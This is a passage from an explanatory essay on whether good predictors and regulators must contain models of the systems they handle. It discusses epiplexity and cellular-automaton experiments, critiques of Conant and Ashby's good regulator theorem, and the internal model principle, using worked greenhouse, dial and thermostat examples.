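| **Lower or upper half** | 2 | 12 |

Adding a feature cannot reduce the number of groups, because the predictor still has to make every distinction the earlier features required. For the same reason, varied tasks can force a predictor to contain more of a model, and the commenter is right to that extent.

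A prediction can reveal less at each tick yet require more distinctions. Predicting which half the dial is in gives only one bit per tick, but the predictor must distinguish all twelve starting positions, because any two of them eventually land in different halves. Predicting both of the first two features gives about 2.6 bits per tick but requires distinguishing only six groups of positions. The number of distinctions required depends on how the rest of the state affects each predicted feature as the system changes.

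The range of times to be predicted also matters. If the task is only to predict which half the dial will be in after a thousand ticks, two groups of starting positions are enough. Positions 4 to 9 lead to the lower half, and the others lead to the upper half. The same is true of random processes. *Computational Mechanics* explains that pasts with the same probabilities for the next symbol may have different probabilities for the next two, so predicting longer futures can require finer distinctions between pasts.

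These requirements limit which starting positions a predictor may treat as the same, but they don't determine how it computes its answers. To predict the half at any tick, it could step through the positions, use the closed formula or look up the answer in a table. A predictor that updates its memory at every tick and can always forecast the whole future from that memory is more constrained, because its states must map onto the groups in a way that respects the dial's movement. It therefore contains at least a homomorphic image of the dial. A predictor that starts from a known position and answers a single question about a distant tick doesn't need to pass through the intermediate groups.

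## Can a predictor too slow to simulate need a larger model than the system itself?

A predictor without enough time to run a system's rule may do better by storing facts about how the system behaves, and those facts can take up much more space than the rule. Finzi and colleagues argue this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* and propose a way to measure how much such a predictor has to learn.

Their argument starts from a puzzle, which is that no predictor can beat the process that generated the data. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.47 bits per toss. Giving heads 0.8 raises the loss to 0.52 bits, and giving it 0.95 raises it to 0.50. In general, if outcomes follow the distribution Q and the predictor uses P, its average loss is

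H(Q) + Σ Q(x) log₂ (Q(x)/P(x)).

The sum is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. So if a short program generated the data, that program gives the best possible predictions, and a predictor seems to gain nothing by learning anything more.

The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program could find perfect play by searching every possible game. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, yet it stores what it learned in tens of millions of numbers. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post about the paper, gives a similar example from mathematics. A short program could list every theorem by generating all possible strings and checking each with the proof software Lean, but this would be hopelessly slow.

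The formula for the loss leaves out running time, but the generating program gives the best predictions only if the predictor has time to compute the probabilities that program implies.

### Patterns in the Game of Life

Suppose a predictor sees a Game of Life board of 1,000 × 1,000 cells and has to predict its state 400 steps later. Applying the rule takes 400 million cell updates. A predictor with enough time to do them all needs only a few lines of code and makes no mistakes.

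A faster method is to recognise familiar patterns. A glider, which has five live cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so if nothing gets in its way, it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal after 400 steps. A square of four live cells stays as it is, and a row of three alternates between horizontal and vertical.

The program must store the shape of each pattern, how it moves or changes, and a way to find it on the board. It must also store what happens when patterns collide. Two gliders may destroy each other or leave debris, depending on their alignment and timing, so different collisions need different entries. This catalogue takes far more space than the rule. An entry is worth adding if it shortens the code for the data by more bits than the entry takes up.

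As in coarse-graining, the predictor replaces many cells with a few larger objects. Its description is longer than an exact simulator's, but it is a less faithful model because it skips the intermediate boards and will be wrong about any collision missing from its catalogue.

The rule determines every entry in the catalogue, so a short program with more time could compute the entries itself, much as Hashlife builds its store of blocks while it runs. A predictor needs the longer description only if it doesn't have time to compute the entries.

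### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues define their two measures as follows:

1. Set a time limit T(n) for data of n bits.
2. Consider every program that can, within this limit, calculate the probability it gives to any n-bit string, and also generate random strings with those probabilities.
3. For each program P, add its length in bits, |P|, to the average number of bits needed to encode the data X using its probabilities.
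4. Choose the program P* with the smallest total, |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], taking the shortest program if there is a tie.

The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, S_T(X), which measures the structure that a predictor with this time limit should learn. The average code length is the data's time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what remains unpredictable within that limit. If the predictor is given a starting state and has to predict a later one, the code covers only the later state.

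As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that only three programs can predict a set of Life boards:

| Program | Time needed | Length (bits) | Code for the data (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guess every cell** | 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,100 |
| **Use a catalogue of patterns** | 10 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| **Run the rule** | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

With a time limit of 5, only guessing is possible, so the epiplexity is 100 bits. With a limit of 100, the catalogue gives the smallest total, and the epiplexity rises to 20,000 bits. With a limit of 1,000, it falls to 500. Extra time can raise or lower the epiplexity, but it can never increase the total, because every program that meets the old limit also meets the new one. With a tenth as many boards, the catalogue would add more bits than it saved, and a predictor with a limit of 100 would get a smaller total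 by guessing.

Some data are hard to predict but give a predictor little to learn. Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a seed of k bits into n bits and passes every fast test of randomness to within ε. Finzi and colleagues prove that for predictors limited to polynomial time, the output's time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε, although its ordinary entropy is at most k. The output's epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε, which is tiny for a good generator. A larger model would not help these predictors, because they cannot find any patterns to store in it.

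### A definition of emergence

Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to define emergence, in which a simple rule produces patterns that call for a much longer description. Let Φ be the rule, X a random starting state of n bits, and Φᵏ(X) the state after k steps. Two observers have time limits T₁ and T₂, and T₁ becomes a vanishing fraction of T₂ as n grows. The system is "epiplexity-emergent" if, for some choice of time limits and of k for each n,

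- S_T₁(Φ(X) | X) − S_T₂(Φ(X) | X) stays within a constant;
- S_T₁(Φᵏ(X) | X) − S_T₂(Φᵏ(X) | X) grows without limit.

The bar means that the observers know the starting state, and they also know n and k. Both can therefore predict one step with programs of about the same length, but the slower observer needs an ever longer program to predict many steps. In Life, both can apply the rule once. To predict many steps, the faster observer repeats the rule, while the slower one uses a catalogue of patterns. A larger board makes more patterns worth including.

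Finzi and colleagues have not proved that Life meets this definition. They expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the patterns.

### Measuring what a network has learned

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, and estimated how many bits it takes to describe the trained network. Counting its weights would be misleading, because a huge network trained on a few examples has learned very little.

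One estimate takes the network's loss on each new batch of data before it trains on that batch, subtracts the loss the finished network would have, and adds up the differences. If the losses on four batches are 10, 6, 4 and 4 bits, and the finished network's loss is 4 bits per batch, the estimate is 6 + 2 = 8 bits. The estimate is low for random data, because the loss never falls, and for a very simple pattern, because the loss falls almost at once.

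The cellular automata experiments used a more rigorous method called requential coding. A "student" network generates candidate training examples, and a "teacher" network, trained on real data, selects which one the student learns from. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the same random seed can regenerate the candidates, so a list of the teacher's choices is enough to reconstruct the trained student. Recording a choice takes few bits if the two networks already make similar predictions.

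The researchers trained networks of many sizes. For each computing budget, which covered both training and prediction, they looked for the smallest total of two lengths: the network's description and the data encoded using the network.

### The cellular automaton experiments

In the first experiment, the networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The researchers ran each automaton for 1,000 steps before recording a starting row, to remove the short-lived patterns that follow a random start. They tested three rules, with these results:

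| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| **15** | Low | Low |
| **30** | High | Low |
| **54** | Medium | High |

Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps, the reversals cancel and every cell has the value that the cell 48 places to its left started with, so the networks learned the task quickly. They made no progress on Rule 30. On Rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide, their loss kept falling slowly.

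The second experiment tested the idea of emergence more directly, using 64 steps of Rule 54. Some networks predicted only the final row, while others also wrote out intermediate rows. The extra rows counted towards both the computing budget and the code length. Writing out 16 rows in total, one for every four steps, gave an advantage, but writing out two, four or eight did not.

With small budgets, direct prediction gave the smaller total, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the networks that wrote out 16 rows gave the smaller total, and both the total and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the direct predictors probably learned more and more moving patterns and collisions, while the networks that wrote out the rows probably learned to apply the rule. This fits the Life argument well, but they inferred it from the loss curves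 and code lengths and did not look inside the networks for a catalogue of patterns.

The results also do not show that the direct predictors lacked the time to simulate. In the first experiment, an ordinary program could compute the later row exactly with 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates. Even the smallest network, with one layer of width 16, has about 3,000 weights and uses them for every cell it predicts, so each row takes roughly 400,000 arithmetic operations. Similarly, the direct predictors in the second experiment had to produce the answer through a fixed number of layers, using weights that training had to find.

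The strict definition of epiplexity allows any program, so the epiplexity of these rows within the same budgets can't be much more than the length of a short simulator. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that considering only one kind of network can distort their estimates. They expect the effect to be small in most cases, but here it is large. Their definition can be restricted to a particular class of models, and the results are better read as measurements of what transformers learn in training.

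Another limitation is that a code for a network shows only that a description of a certain length is enough. Showing that a predictor needs a description that long would require ruling out every shorter program that predicts as well within the time limit.

### When the predictor has to work backwards

A predictor may also need to be larger than the generating program if it has to infer something the generator had from the start. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. To predict the murderer's name, a reader has to work it out from the clues, whereas the author may have chosen the murderer before writing them.

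They tested this with four steps of Rule 30 on a row of 32 cells, hiding up to five of the starting cells from the network. With h cells hidden, the loss settled at h bits, the theoretical minimum. The computation needed to reach that minimum grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network tried all 2ʰ possible settings of the hidden cells and discarded those that didn't fit. The estimated epiplexity also rose with h.

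Another test used random sequences of eight symbols, where each symbol had its own probabilities for what came next. The network was given these probabilities for some symbols and had to estimate the rest from the sequence. The estimated epiplexity was higher when some of the probabilities were hidden than when all or none were.

These tests show that prediction can require a method that the generator never used, but that method can be short. A few lines of code could try all 32 combinations of five hidden cells, or count how often one symbol follows another. Finzi and colleagues think it is likely, but have not proved, that the best predictor's program can exceed the generator's length by any amount, even if the predictor has more time than the generator.

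### What rests on proof

The proved results do not show that a slow predictor needs a model larger than the system itself. The result about pseudorandom generators depends on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist and concerns data with almost no epiplexity.

Under a similar assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that for some data of n bits, epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n, so doubling the length of the data adds only a constant to the lower bound. The proof doesn't identify any particular data of this kind. It uses a program containing a secret key to generate the data. That program meets the time limit and gives the true probabilities, so the best predictor can't be longer than it. The theorem shows that epiplexity can grow without limit, but not that it can exceed the length of the generating program.

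Another theorem shows that the order of prediction matters. Let f be a one-way permutation, a one-way function that gives every input a different output of the same length. For polynomial-time predictors, the total time-bounded entropy is higher if f(x) comes before x than if x comes first, and the difference eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. This is a precise version of Yudkowsky's point about a hash printed before its text, but time-bounded entropy measures how random the data look, not how large the predictor is.

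The case for larger models therefore rests on the Life argument, which is plausible but unproved, and on experiments with particular networks. A chess experiment by Finzi and colleagues adds some support. They trained networks on records that gave either the moves and then the final board, or the board and then the moves. The second order is harder because the network has to infer how the board came about, and it led to a higher loss and a higher estimated epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had seen the board first were better at judging which player was ahead.

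### Later work

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the average code length of the student network and call the simpler estimate from the loss curve non-rigorous. Their own code describes the student exactly, but not the teacher. It also never gets shorter during training, so it still counts information the student has forgotten.

They found that larger networks needed fewer bits to describe than smaller ones at the same loss. A predictor with more weights can therefore be a smaller model, measured by the bits needed to describe it. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither estimate gives a low-compute signal for adjusting a network as it trains.

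*Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) applies epiplexity to markets and stresses that it depends on the observer, the computing budget and how the data are represented. If a simulator generates the price paths, their epiplexity can fall sharply for a learner who has the simulator's code.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of epiplexity: the information that an agent's internal state carries about its particular environment, and the description length defined by Finzi and colleagues. The two differ in the Game of Life. Storing a catalogue of gliders and collisions gives someone who already knows the rule no more information about it, in Shannon's sense, but can make the predictor's program much longer.

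## What does the good regulator theorem prove?

The good regulator theorem shows that the simplest of a system's most successful regulators never choose their actions at random. A regulator is a device, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, that acts to keep some outcome steady or good despite disturbances. The LessWrong commenter cited the theorem to support the claim that a revealing predictor has to contain something like a simulation. Conant and Ashby made similarly strong claims for it. Engineers had regarded making a model as one of many ways to design a regulator, but Conant and Ashby thought the theorem showed that it was necessary. They also concluded that the brain must model its environment, because it regulates its owner's survival.

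### The set-up

One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant as it flies past. They divide such a situation into several parts:

- D, the disturbances, such as the wind, the light and the angle at which the bird arrives;
- S, the state of the system, which here covers the bird and the gun;
- R, the regulator's action, which here comes from the hunter's brain;
- Z, the outcome, such as a hit or a miss.

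The disturbances affect the outcome Z only through the state S and the action R, so Z = ψ(R, S) for a fixed function ψ. Each state has a fixed probability. A regulator is a rule p(R|S) that gives the probability of each action in each state.

Conant and Ashby consider three measures of a regulator's success: whether every outcome is on a list of good outcomes, whether some numerical error is small on average, and how low the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is. They choose entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish caught by a trawler. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator gives a lower H(Z).

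### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about "the simplest optimal regulator". Conant and Ashby say informally that "the regulator's actions are merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". That is, the regulator's action R equals h(S), where S is the state of the system, so anyone who knows h and S can work out what the regulator will do.

As an example, suppose that a greenhouse controller can heat, do nothing or open the vents. The weather is cold on half of all days, mild on a quarter and hot on a quarter. The temperature inside depends on the weather and the action:

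| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Open vents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cold** | Right | Cool | Freezing |
| **Mild** | Too warm | Right | Right |
| **Hot** | Scorching | Too warm | Right |

The proof starts with a lemma that all the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Suppose a controller gets the temperature right on cold and mild days, but on hot days it opens the vents only half the time and otherwise does nothing. The greenhouse is then too warm on one day in eight, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.54 bits. Opening the vents on three quarters of hot days lowers the entropy to 0.34 bits, and opening them on every hot day lowers it to zero.

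The same adjustment works in general. If a regulator uses two actions in one state and they lead to different outcomes, using one action a little more often and the other a little less moves probability from one outcome to the other. Moving it towards the outcome that is more common overall, or in either direction if they are equally common, makes the distribution less even and so lowers the entropy. A regulator that mixes such actions therefore can't be optimal.

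The lemma still allows a regulator to choose at random between actions that have the same result. On a mild day, doing nothing and opening the vents both give the right temperature. All three of these controllers are therefore optimal:

| Controller | Cold | Mild | Hot | Entropy of outcome | Is the action a function of the weather? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three-action** | Heat | Do nothing | Open vents | 0 | Yes |
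| **Two-action** | Heat | Open vents | Open vents | 0 | Yes |
| **Coin-tossing** | Heat | Toss a coin to decide whether to open vents | Open vents | 0 | No |

Conant and Ashby finish the proof by removing this randomness. For each state, they pick one action that the optimal regulator uses and make the regulator always use it in that state. The outcomes stay the same, so the new regulator is still optimal, and its action is a function of the state.

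In the proof, "simplest" rules out randomness but allows needless distinctions. The two-action controller doesn't have to tell mild days from hot ones, yet the three-action controller counts as equally simple. If the state S also included the day of the week, even a controller that opened the vents on mild Tuesdays and did nothing on other mild days would count as simplest.

### Low entropy and good outcomes

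The proof moves probability towards the more common outcome, whether or not it is the better one. Suppose the greenhouse controller had a fourth setting that burned the greenhouse down in any weather. A controller that always used this setting would produce the same outcome every day and would therefore count as optimal.

The result barely depends on how "good" is defined. Conant and Ashby define a good regulator as one that keeps the outcome regular. Suppose instead that each outcome has a score, and a regulator is optimal if its average score is as high as possible. In each state, some action has the best score, and a regulator that always picks one such action does at least as well as one that picks at random. So some optimal regulator still chooses its action as a function of the state. John Wentworth restates the theorem this way in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and finds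 this version simpler and more intuitive.

### A forecast as a regulator

To apply the theorem to prediction, let S be the number a forecaster wants to predict, R the forecast, and Z the error S − R. The regulator's job is then to keep the error steady.

If error is measured by its entropy, a forecast that is always off by the same amount counts as perfect. Suppose one forecaster's temperatures are always three degrees too low, while another's are exactly right nine days out of ten and one degree too low on the tenth. The entropy of the first forecaster's error is zero and that of the second's is about 0.47 bits, so the second does worse by this measure. The second does much better by root-mean-square error, at about 0.3 degrees against three. Conant and Ashby remark that the two measures tend to agree for numerical outcomes, although mathematicians can devise examples where they don't. A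 constant bias is a simple example of such disagreement if the target is an error of zero.

We can fix this problem by adding back the three degrees, if we know about them, or by defining success as zero error. But the only forecast with no error is R = S, so h just leaves its input unchanged. This makes the theorem nearly empty, because we don't need a theorem to show that a perfect forecast equals the thing it forecasts.

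The theorem also doesn't restrict how the forecaster computes R. If S is the position of the twelve-position dial after a thousand ticks, the same function h relates forecast and position whether the forecaster steps through the positions, uses the closed formula or looks up the answer in a table. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether a perfect predictor must simulate the dial.

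### What the regulator can see

In the proof, the regulator chooses its action with full knowledge of the state. Wentworth points out that Conant and Ashby first describe a different problem, in which the regulator has to choose its action from information it receives about the disturbances. Conant and Ashby don't mention the change.

A forecaster with full knowledge of the state would already know the answer. Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow, and that the evening sky correctly indicates which is coming nine times out of ten. Let S be the weather and R the forecast, with 1 for rain and 0 for dry. The entropy of the error S − R is about 0.57 bits if the forecaster always follows the sky, and one bit if she makes the same forecast every day. Following the sky gives the lowest entropy she can achieve, but her forecast is then a function of the sky and not of the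 weather, because she forecasts dry weather on one rainy day in ten.

The theorem's conclusion is therefore false for this forecaster, even though she makes the best possible use of what she can see. It is also false for most real forecasts, since they are sometimes wrong.

Wentworth notes that the original proof still works if the regulator sees only some input X, as long as X is enough to determine the target's state S. When it isn't, his repaired theorem uses the posterior, the probability distribution over S given X.

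Even if X determines S, the regulator may not compute S. Suppose the weather at the greenhouse depends entirely on the month. A timer that stores a setting for each month could then control the temperature perfectly. Its action is a function of the weather, because it always heats when the weather is cold, but nothing in the timer represents the weather. Wentworth describes the theorem's result in such cases as an equivalence. The timer behaves just like a controller that first computes the weather and then selects a setting, but it may not take those steps.

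### How much of the system h can leave out

A regulator can ignore any part of the state that doesn't affect which action is best. Let the state consist of two fair bits, a and b, and let the outcome be a − R, so that b has no effect. A regulator that sets R = a is optimal:

| State (a, b) | Action R | Outcome a − R |
|---|---|---|
| **(0, 0)** | 0 | 0 |
| **(0, 1)** | 0 | 0 |
| **(1, 0)** | 1 | 0 |
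| **(1, 1)** | 1 | 0 |

The function h merges the four states into two, so b cannot be recovered from the regulator's action. The same would be true if b were a million bits long. If R is a "model" of S, it is a lossy one, like a weather forecast that includes only whether it will rain tomorrow.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes the mapping in the 1970 theorem as one that preserves "task-relevant structure". The LessWrong post *some remarks on regulator theorems no one asked for* makes a similar point about controllers designed to reduce the error, the difference between a system's output and a reference signal, to zero. Modelling the whole signal is enough, but the controller needs to model only the parts that affect whether the error goes to zero.

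The function h also doesn't have to preserve the system's dynamics, as a homomorphism must, because the theorem concerns a single action in a single state.

For example, suppose a regulator has to set a switch to "low" whenever the dial is in its lower half and to "high" whenever it is in its upper half. The best regulator's action is a function of the dial's position, so by Conant and Ashby's standard the regulator is a model of the dial. But the half the dial is in now doesn't determine which half it will be in next, so the switch's current setting isn't enough to predict its setting after the next tick, and the regulator has to keep reading the dial.

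### What counts as a model

Wentworth calls the paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading he has ever seen on a mathematics paper. Making a model usually means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from some information about it. Under the theorem's definition, any function of the system's state is a model, so a wire that passes on the state unchanged would count as a model of a very complicated system. The controller that burns down the greenhouse every day, whatever the weather, would count as a model of the weather, since a constant is also a function of the state.

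Conant and Ashby knew that the definition was doing much of the work. They go through several meanings of "isomorphism" and admit that, with so many available, one could seemingly make almost any assertion true by adjusting the definitions. They then settle on a weak one. If the regulator and the system receive the same input i, and respond with ρ(i) and σ(i), it requires only that some function h satisfies

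ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) for every i.

Unlike an ordinary isomorphism, h may merge any number of states.

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, h would be called a policy. A policy gives an action for each state, whereas a model predicts what would happen after any action in any state. For the greenhouse, a policy has three entries, one for each kind of weather, but a model needs all nine cells of the table of outcomes. The three-action controller works perfectly without a record of what would happen if it turned on the heating on a hot day.

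Nobody has to know the other entries to design the controller, although Conant and Ashby argue that a successful regulator implies that a model has been built, either deliberately or gradually as the regulator improved. A gardener could try settings at random in each kind of weather and keep the first one that gave the right temperature. She would end up with a perfect policy without necessarily having tried every setting or written down the results of those that failed.

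Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem shows only that some good regulators are models, although the original paper's title claims that all of them are. They note that John Baez and Wentworth had already made this criticism in blog posts. The coin-tossing controller, for example, is as successful as the other two, but its action is not a function of the weather.

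Conant and Ashby acknowledge this gap in their comments on the theorem. They answer that the optimal regulators that aren't models are all unnecessarily complex. This is true if complexity means randomness, but a random regulator may be easier to build. For example, a greenhouse vent with a loose latch might stay open or fall shut on mild days, when its position doesn't matter. Making the vent behave consistently would require a better latch and would not improve the temperature.

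The title still has a sound idea behind it. If no single action gives the right outcome in two different states, a perfect regulator has to act differently in those states. Any controller that always keeps the greenhouse at the right temperature must respond differently to cold and hot days. Predictors of the dial faced the same kind of requirement. This requirement applies even to the coin-tossing controller, but it doesn't determine what a regulator contains beyond those distinctions.

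### The dispute over thermostats

An ordinary thermostat measures the temperature of the room, which is the outcome it controls. It doesn't measure things that disturb the temperature, such as the weather outside or the number of people in the room. Critics therefore argue that the theorem doesn't apply to thermostats, or to any other device that senses the variable it controls. In the theorem, the state affects the action, which affects the outcome, but with a thermostat the outcome also affects the action.

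Conant and Ashby anticipated a version of this objection. They call a regulator "error-controlled" if it reacts to an error that has already occurred, and "cause-controlled" if it reacts to the disturbance itself. They insist that their argument includes error-controlled regulators, because these also receive information about the disturbances, though later and through the system.

Their example is a cow, which has a centre in its brain that generates more heat when its blood cools. This centre is error-controlled, since it can't act until the blood has cooled. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without falling first. Nerves in the skin detect the cold air and the cow's body responds before its blood can cool, so the error-controlled centre is only a reserve.

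Conant and Ashby regard error control as primitive and inferior because it always leaves some variation in the outcome, whereas cause control can in principle remove all of it. They have cause-controlled regulation in mind for the rest of the paper, although they expect much of what they prove to hold for error control too.

Defenders of the theorem reply that dividing time into steps removes the circle. The state is everything that affects the room at noon, including its temperature. The action is the heater's setting for the next minute, and the outcome is the temperature at 12:01. That temperature then becomes part of the state for the following minute. No variable affects itself, so each minute has the same form as the problem in the theorem.

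Heat takes a while to reach the sensor, so dividing time into steps much shorter than that delay loses almost nothing. This largely answers critics who object that a room has no natural time step and that cutting time into steps produces an endless chain of variables.

The thermostat still doesn't measure the whole state. If it is about to get colder outside, or someone has just opened a window, the thermostat registers neither until the room cools. The proof requires a regulator that can choose its action with full knowledge of the state, so it doesn't cover the unrolled thermostat either.

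Many thermostats switch the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Between the two, the heater keeps its previous setting, so it may be either on or off at the same temperature. Its action therefore isn't a function of the room's temperature. It is a function of the state only if the state includes the heater's previous setting, in which case the regulator is partly a "model" of itself.

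The theorem concerns only regulators that achieve the lowest possible entropy. A thermostat lets the temperature drift up and down, so it isn't optimal in that sense and doesn't contradict the theorem. It is still a counterexample to the broader idea that a regulator needs a good model to do its job well.

To see why, suppose a house loses heat in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. A cause-controlled heater has no indoor thermometer and sets its power from the outdoor temperature alone. To keep the house at 20 °C, it needs an estimate of how much heat the house loses per degree of difference. If that estimate is 10% too low, the house settles at 18.5 °C when it is 5 °C outside, and at 17 °C when it is −10 °C outside. Heat from people, ovens and sunlight adds further errors unless the heater can measure that too.

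A thermostat that switches on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C keeps the house close to 20 °C in both kinds of weather, as long as the heater is powerful enough. It doesn't need a figure for the heat loss, because each temperature reading reflects the combined effect of the insulation, the weather and everything else. Cause control can do better, but only with an accurate model and information about every important disturbance.

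## Under what conditions must a good regulator or predictor carry a model?

A thermostat doesn't need a model because it can keep measuring the room's temperature. A regulator or predictor that has to act on information it can no longer get must carry that information itself. Several later theorems state versions of this idea precisely, but their assumptions and definitions of a model differ.

### Remembering enough for later bets

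In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth adds a memory to the 1970 set-up. The regulator receives some information X, stores something about it in a memory M, and then loses access to X. Later it receives more information, Y, and chooses its action using only M and Y. Y can change the problem the regulator faces, for example by setting the price of a bet.

Suppose an agent looks at the evening sky, which makes the chance of rain tomorrow 20%, 50% or 80%. A bookmaker then offers it a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The agent should buy the ticket whenever the chance of rain is higher than the price:

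| Chance of rain | Ticket costs 0.3 | Ticket costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | Refuse | Refuse |
| **50%** | Buy | Refuse |
| **80%** | Buy | Buy |

If the agent knows that the price will be 0.6, it only has to remember whether the chance of rain was 80%. If the price could also be 0.3, it has to remember which of the three skies it saw, because the correct pair of answers is different for each. When the three skies are equally common, the memory it needs rises from 0.92 to 1.58 bits.

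Wentworth proves that the memory must hold exactly the posterior given X under four conditions:

- the regulator makes the decisions with the highest expected score;
- it receives information at two times and has to keep what it learned from X until it acts;
- it stores as little information as it can without lowering its score;
- for any two different posteriors that X could produce, there is some Y for which the best actions differ.

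The regulator's memory differs between two skies exactly when they give different posteriors. If two skies give the same posterior, the same decisions are best after both at every price, so remembering which sky it was would waste memory. If the posteriors differ, some price calls for different decisions, and a regulator that had stored the same thing for both skies would make the wrong decision after one of them.

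The regulator can encode the posterior in any way. It could store the letters A, B and C for the three chances of rain, and anyone who knew the code could recover the percentages. The result resembles the one about causal states, which group pasts that give the same forecast. It also applies to a forecaster who must later answer one of many possible questions, where the questions replace the bets.

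A regulator need not carry a model if any of the conditions fails. If its memory isn't limited, it can store a photograph of the sky and work out the odds of rain only when a bet is offered. If small losses are acceptable, it can treat a 50% and a 51% chance of rain as the same. The proof also doesn't account for computing time. For example, if X is the hash of a text and the bets are about the text, the posterior may single out one text that a regulator with limited time can't find.

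Unlike the 1970 theorem, this theorem constrains something inside the regulator. But it covers only what the memory holds while the regulator waits, not how the regulator arrived at it. A table that converts the colour of the sky into a letter would satisfy the theorem. The memory needs to hold information about how clouds form or move only if some later bet depends on it.

One reader of the essay concluded that neural networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use models of their environments. That goes further than the proof, which requires perfect decisions and the smallest possible memory, neither of which training guarantees.

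### Cancelling a disturbance completely

The internal model principle, which the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in the 1970s, applies to regulators that must remove an error completely. *The Algorithmic Regulator* summarises it as requiring the controller to contain a copy of whatever generates the disturbance. To cancel a constant disturbance, the controller needs an integrator, which keeps a running total of past errors. To cancel a sine wave, it needs an oscillator with the same frequency.

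Suppose a cold wind takes one degree an hour from a greenhouse, and half of any shortfall in temperature remains an hour later. If s is the shortfall and u the heating, then

s(t+1) = 0.5s(t) + 1 − u(t).

A heater that responds only to the present shortfall can't remove it, because at zero shortfall the heater would switch off and the wind would cool the greenhouse again. For example, if the heater supplies half a degree of heat for each degree of shortfall, the greenhouse stays one degree too cold.

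Now add a stored number m, which starts at zero and increases by the shortfall every hour, and set the heating to u = m + 1.5s:

| Hour | Shortfall s | Stored number m | Heating u |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **2** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **3** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After two hours the error is gone and m equals the strength of the wind. From then on m stays constant, as the wind does.

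A heater permanently set to 1 would also cancel this wind. But if it delivered 10% less heat than expected, the greenhouse would settle 0.2 degrees too cold. With the integrator, m would rise to about 1.11 and the error would still disappear. The principle therefore requires an internal model only in robust controllers, which still remove the error completely when the system differs slightly from its design.

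If the wind strengthens and weakens in a wave that repeats every six hours, its changing part follows the rule

d(t+1) = d(t) − d(t−1),

which produces sequences such as 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 and then 0 again. A controller with two stored numbers that follow this rule can produce a wave of any size and timing with the same period. Feedback from the error adjusts the size and timing until the two waves cancel. If the wind's period is really seven hours, the rule is wrong and some error remains.

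The controller needs the copy because an error of zero carries no information about the disturbance. To keep the error at zero, the controller must keep producing the cancelling signal from its own state. This is a strict sense of "model", since the controller's state must change by the same rule as the disturbance. The controller needs a copy of only the disturbance, not the greenhouse, although its designer must know enough about the greenhouse to keep the feedback stable.

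The principle doesn't apply to an ordinary on/off thermostat, because the thermostat never removes the error completely. Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* adds that the principle is most precise for linear systems and has no equally general version for non-linear systems without further assumptions.

### A Bayesian reading of the principle

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a version that does not require linearity. They separate four assumptions:

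1. An environment runs by itself and disturbs a second system, the plant. A controller observes the plant and acts on it.
2. From any starting state, all three eventually reach a set of target states and stay there.
3. Once they are there, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
4. Once they are there, the state of the environment determines the states of the plant and the controller.

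Assumptions 1 to 3 imply that the settled controller is a homomorphic image of the whole settled system. With assumption 4, it is also a homomorphic image of the environment alone. In the greenhouse, for example, each constant wind leads to its own stored number, and both the wind and the number then stay the same.

The result for the whole system follows almost immediately from assumption 3. The controller's state is part of the system's state, so if it updates independently of the rest, the map that keeps the controller's state and discards everything else is already a homomorphism. The result therefore depends mostly on this assumption, and Baltieri and colleagues point out that many controllers violate it. When there is noise and the target allows a margin of error, the controller has to keep reacting to the plant to stay within the margin. They also find assumption 4 hard to motivate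 at all.

They then prove that an observer can always interpret a controller that contains a model in this sense as a Bayesian reasoner, which is what many cognitive scientists think the brain is. The observer treats each state of the controller as a belief about which states of the world are possible. These beliefs have no probabilities, and they change over time as a consistent reasoner's would.

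But this is a very limited kind of reasoning, because observations have no effect on the beliefs. In the settled greenhouse, an observer can interpret m = 1 as a belief that the wind cools the greenhouse by one degree an hour. An hour later the belief is the same, and the thermometer reading has not affected it. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that Bayesian filtering, which revises beliefs about a changing world as observations arrive, is a more general notion of a model than the one in the internal model principle.

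### How much a regulator has to sense

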